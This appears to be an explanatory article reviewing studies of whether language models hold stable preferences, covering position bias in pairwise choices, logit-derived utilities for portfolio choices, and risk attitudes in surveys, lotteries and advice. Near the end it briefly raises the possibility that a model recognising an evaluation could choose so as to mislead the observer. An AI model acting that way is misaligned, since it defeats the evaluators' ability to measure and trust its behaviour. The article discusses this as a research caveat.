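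Nearly all the models preferred the 20 artificial questions to the others. Wang and colleagues created these questions by letting models write essays on any topic, then having Llama 3.3 70B write questions that would elicit similar essays. They call the result a preference for "leisure". It could also be a preference for questions written by a language model, and they acknowledge that features correlated with their labels may drive some of their results.

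One study measured consistency by the share of triples in which a model picked A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models had fewer such cycles among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. Position effects contribute to this result. If the order of each pair is random, a model that always takes the first option produces cycles in a quarter of all triples, the same rate as a model that chooses at random.

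When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position effects, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for work assignments, which could easily be chance. They prefer the figures for all the models, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but an observer who wants to recover a utility needs to know whether a cycle comes from a position effect, which they may be able to subtract, or from an unstable ranking, in which case there is no utility to recover.

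### What the correction for position assumes

Position had a large effect on the models' choices. Between two equally attractive work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B was 257 times as likely to choose the first as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the second of two equally attractive questions about 84% of the time, but the first of two equally attractive assignments about 76% of the time. The effect was smaller, on average, for models that reasoned before answering.

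Wang and colleagues separate position from preference by assuming that

log-odds of choosing the first option = v_1 − v_2 + α,

where v_1 and v_2 are the values of the two options and α is a bonus for coming first. They estimate one α for each model in each dataset. This is a distortion model with one unknown parameter, and it assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair.

The assumption fails if position affects attention instead of value. Suppose that half the time a model takes the first option without reading the second, and when it reads both options it picks its favourite 90% of the time. It then chooses the first option in 95% of trials when that is its favourite and in 55% when it isn't. The formula fits these figures with α = 1.57 and a preference of 80%, which understates the true 90%. If the model's true preference were only 60%, the best α would be 1.12. An analyst could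 look for this pattern by estimating α separately for strong and weak preferences. The change of sign for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that the bonus can also depend on the type of task.

The correction can't detect distortions unrelated to position. The models favored well-written questions and strongly avoided obscene ones. The fitted values include both effects, whether they are preferences or responses to a frame.

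The fitted scale also ranks questions that were never paired with each other. Wang and colleagues divided the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and offered only pairs from within a group, so the ranking across groups depends on a statistical device that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

### Stated preferences, lotteries and advice

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, using outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that larger and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues found the same trend for tasks. Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested because Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence when they varied the details of the outcomes.

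A model's statements can be coherent and still predict its behaviour poorly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models stated and the actions they took. They also cite *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect.

In one experiment on attitudes to risk, models' statements about themselves were better evidence than their choices. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models in three ways. The models answered personality surveys, chose between lotteries and sure payments, and responded to real people's dilemmas, such as whether to leave a job and retrain. The study excluded 25 models that couldn't do the tasks well enough or answered too erratically. Among the other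 29, survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not.

More capable models were more consistent in all three settings, so noise alone doesn't explain the poor predictions from lotteries. With prizes of $10, many models treated the lottery as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher average payout. Those choices maximise expected money, which is a valid utility, so they would pass any test for one. Prizes of $1,000 or more revealed differences between models, but these differences still didn't predict the advice. Most Claude models, for instance, looked fairly willing to take risks in the surveys and fairly cautious in the large lotteries.

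A model could reasonably take more or less risk itself than it advises someone else to take. Fish and colleagues tested whether the models were just matching the attitudes of the person asking, and detected no such effect. A utility that fits a model's lottery choices well could therefore still predict its advice badly.

### Reading a utility from a model's internal scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven models whose internals are open to inspection, they could read the *logit*, the score a model computes for each possible reply before it picks one. The difference between two letters' logits determines the odds of choosing one over the other,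 so they didn't have to infer these models' preferences from repeated choices.

Buchanan and Foster prove that generating text from a language model's logits is mathematically equivalent to a standard economic model of choice, with the logits as utilities. The equivalence holds for any text a language model generates, so it doesn't show that the model has stable preferences. The logits also include any bonus for an option's position, so an observer who reads them directly gets a precise as-if utility that still contains the distortions.

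The researchers removed the position bonus by showing each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. The corrected choices were orderly in most respects. All 12 models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse on both counts. When two comparisons implied the result of a third, every model made the implied choice in at least 86% of cases, and four models made it in all cases.

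The models did badly on two other tests. In one, the two portfolios were identical, and nine of the models put more than 95% of their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But a bonus for one letter that decides ties can also decide near-ties between different portfolios.

The other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. This should not affect the odds of choosing one original over the other, but it did for every model. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to the odds changing by about 17%, down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. The ranking of two portfolios was usually stable, but the strength of the preference depended on which other portfolios were offered.

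Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the dislike of risk. β was positive for every model and ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. To accept a standard deviation of 20% instead, a model at the low end would need about 1 extra percentage point of return, and one at the high end about 4.5. For the seven open models, this formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the corrected logit gaps.

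### How much a good fit establishes

These experiments show that language models' choices are regular, since models that chose at random would not share a ranking of question types or consistently recognise a better portfolio. For some models in some settings, the evidence also supports a stable as-if utility. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-3.5's choices under the original wording of prices and from the portfolio choices after correction for position. The evidence from the moral survey is not strong enough to support such a utility.

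The evidence for a single utility across settings is much weaker. Rewording the prices disrupted GPT-3.5's choices, and models' choices between lotteries didn't predict the advice they gave. Each model may have a single utility, with different distortions affecting its choices in different settings. Or it may have a separate utility, or just a separate habit, for each setting. Collecting more choices of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations.

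Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, and its choices closely matched each target. The target could be considered the model's true utility, since the developer intended it, or a learned distortion of the model's earlier attitude to risk. The portfolio choices fit both descriptions equally well. Checking whether the training also changed the model's advice about careers or health would help distinguish them, since a narrow habit of answering portfolio questions should not affect that advice.

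A system that recognised such a test could also make choices to mislead the observer. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often detect evaluations, but they consider this less of a threat to their own results because the choices had real consequences and no obviously right answer.

The agreement between models' survey answers and their advice is the best evidence so far that something carries over from one setting to another. Grok 4.20 rated its likelihood of taking a skydiving class at 6 out of 7 and said its personality was drawn to exploration, while GPT 5.6 Terra gave a 3. Grok's advice was also about four times as likely as GPT's to be the riskier of the two. But a personality that Grok's developer trained it to display could produce both the survey answer and the advice. An observer would have to decide whether that personality is the model's utility or a distortion of it.
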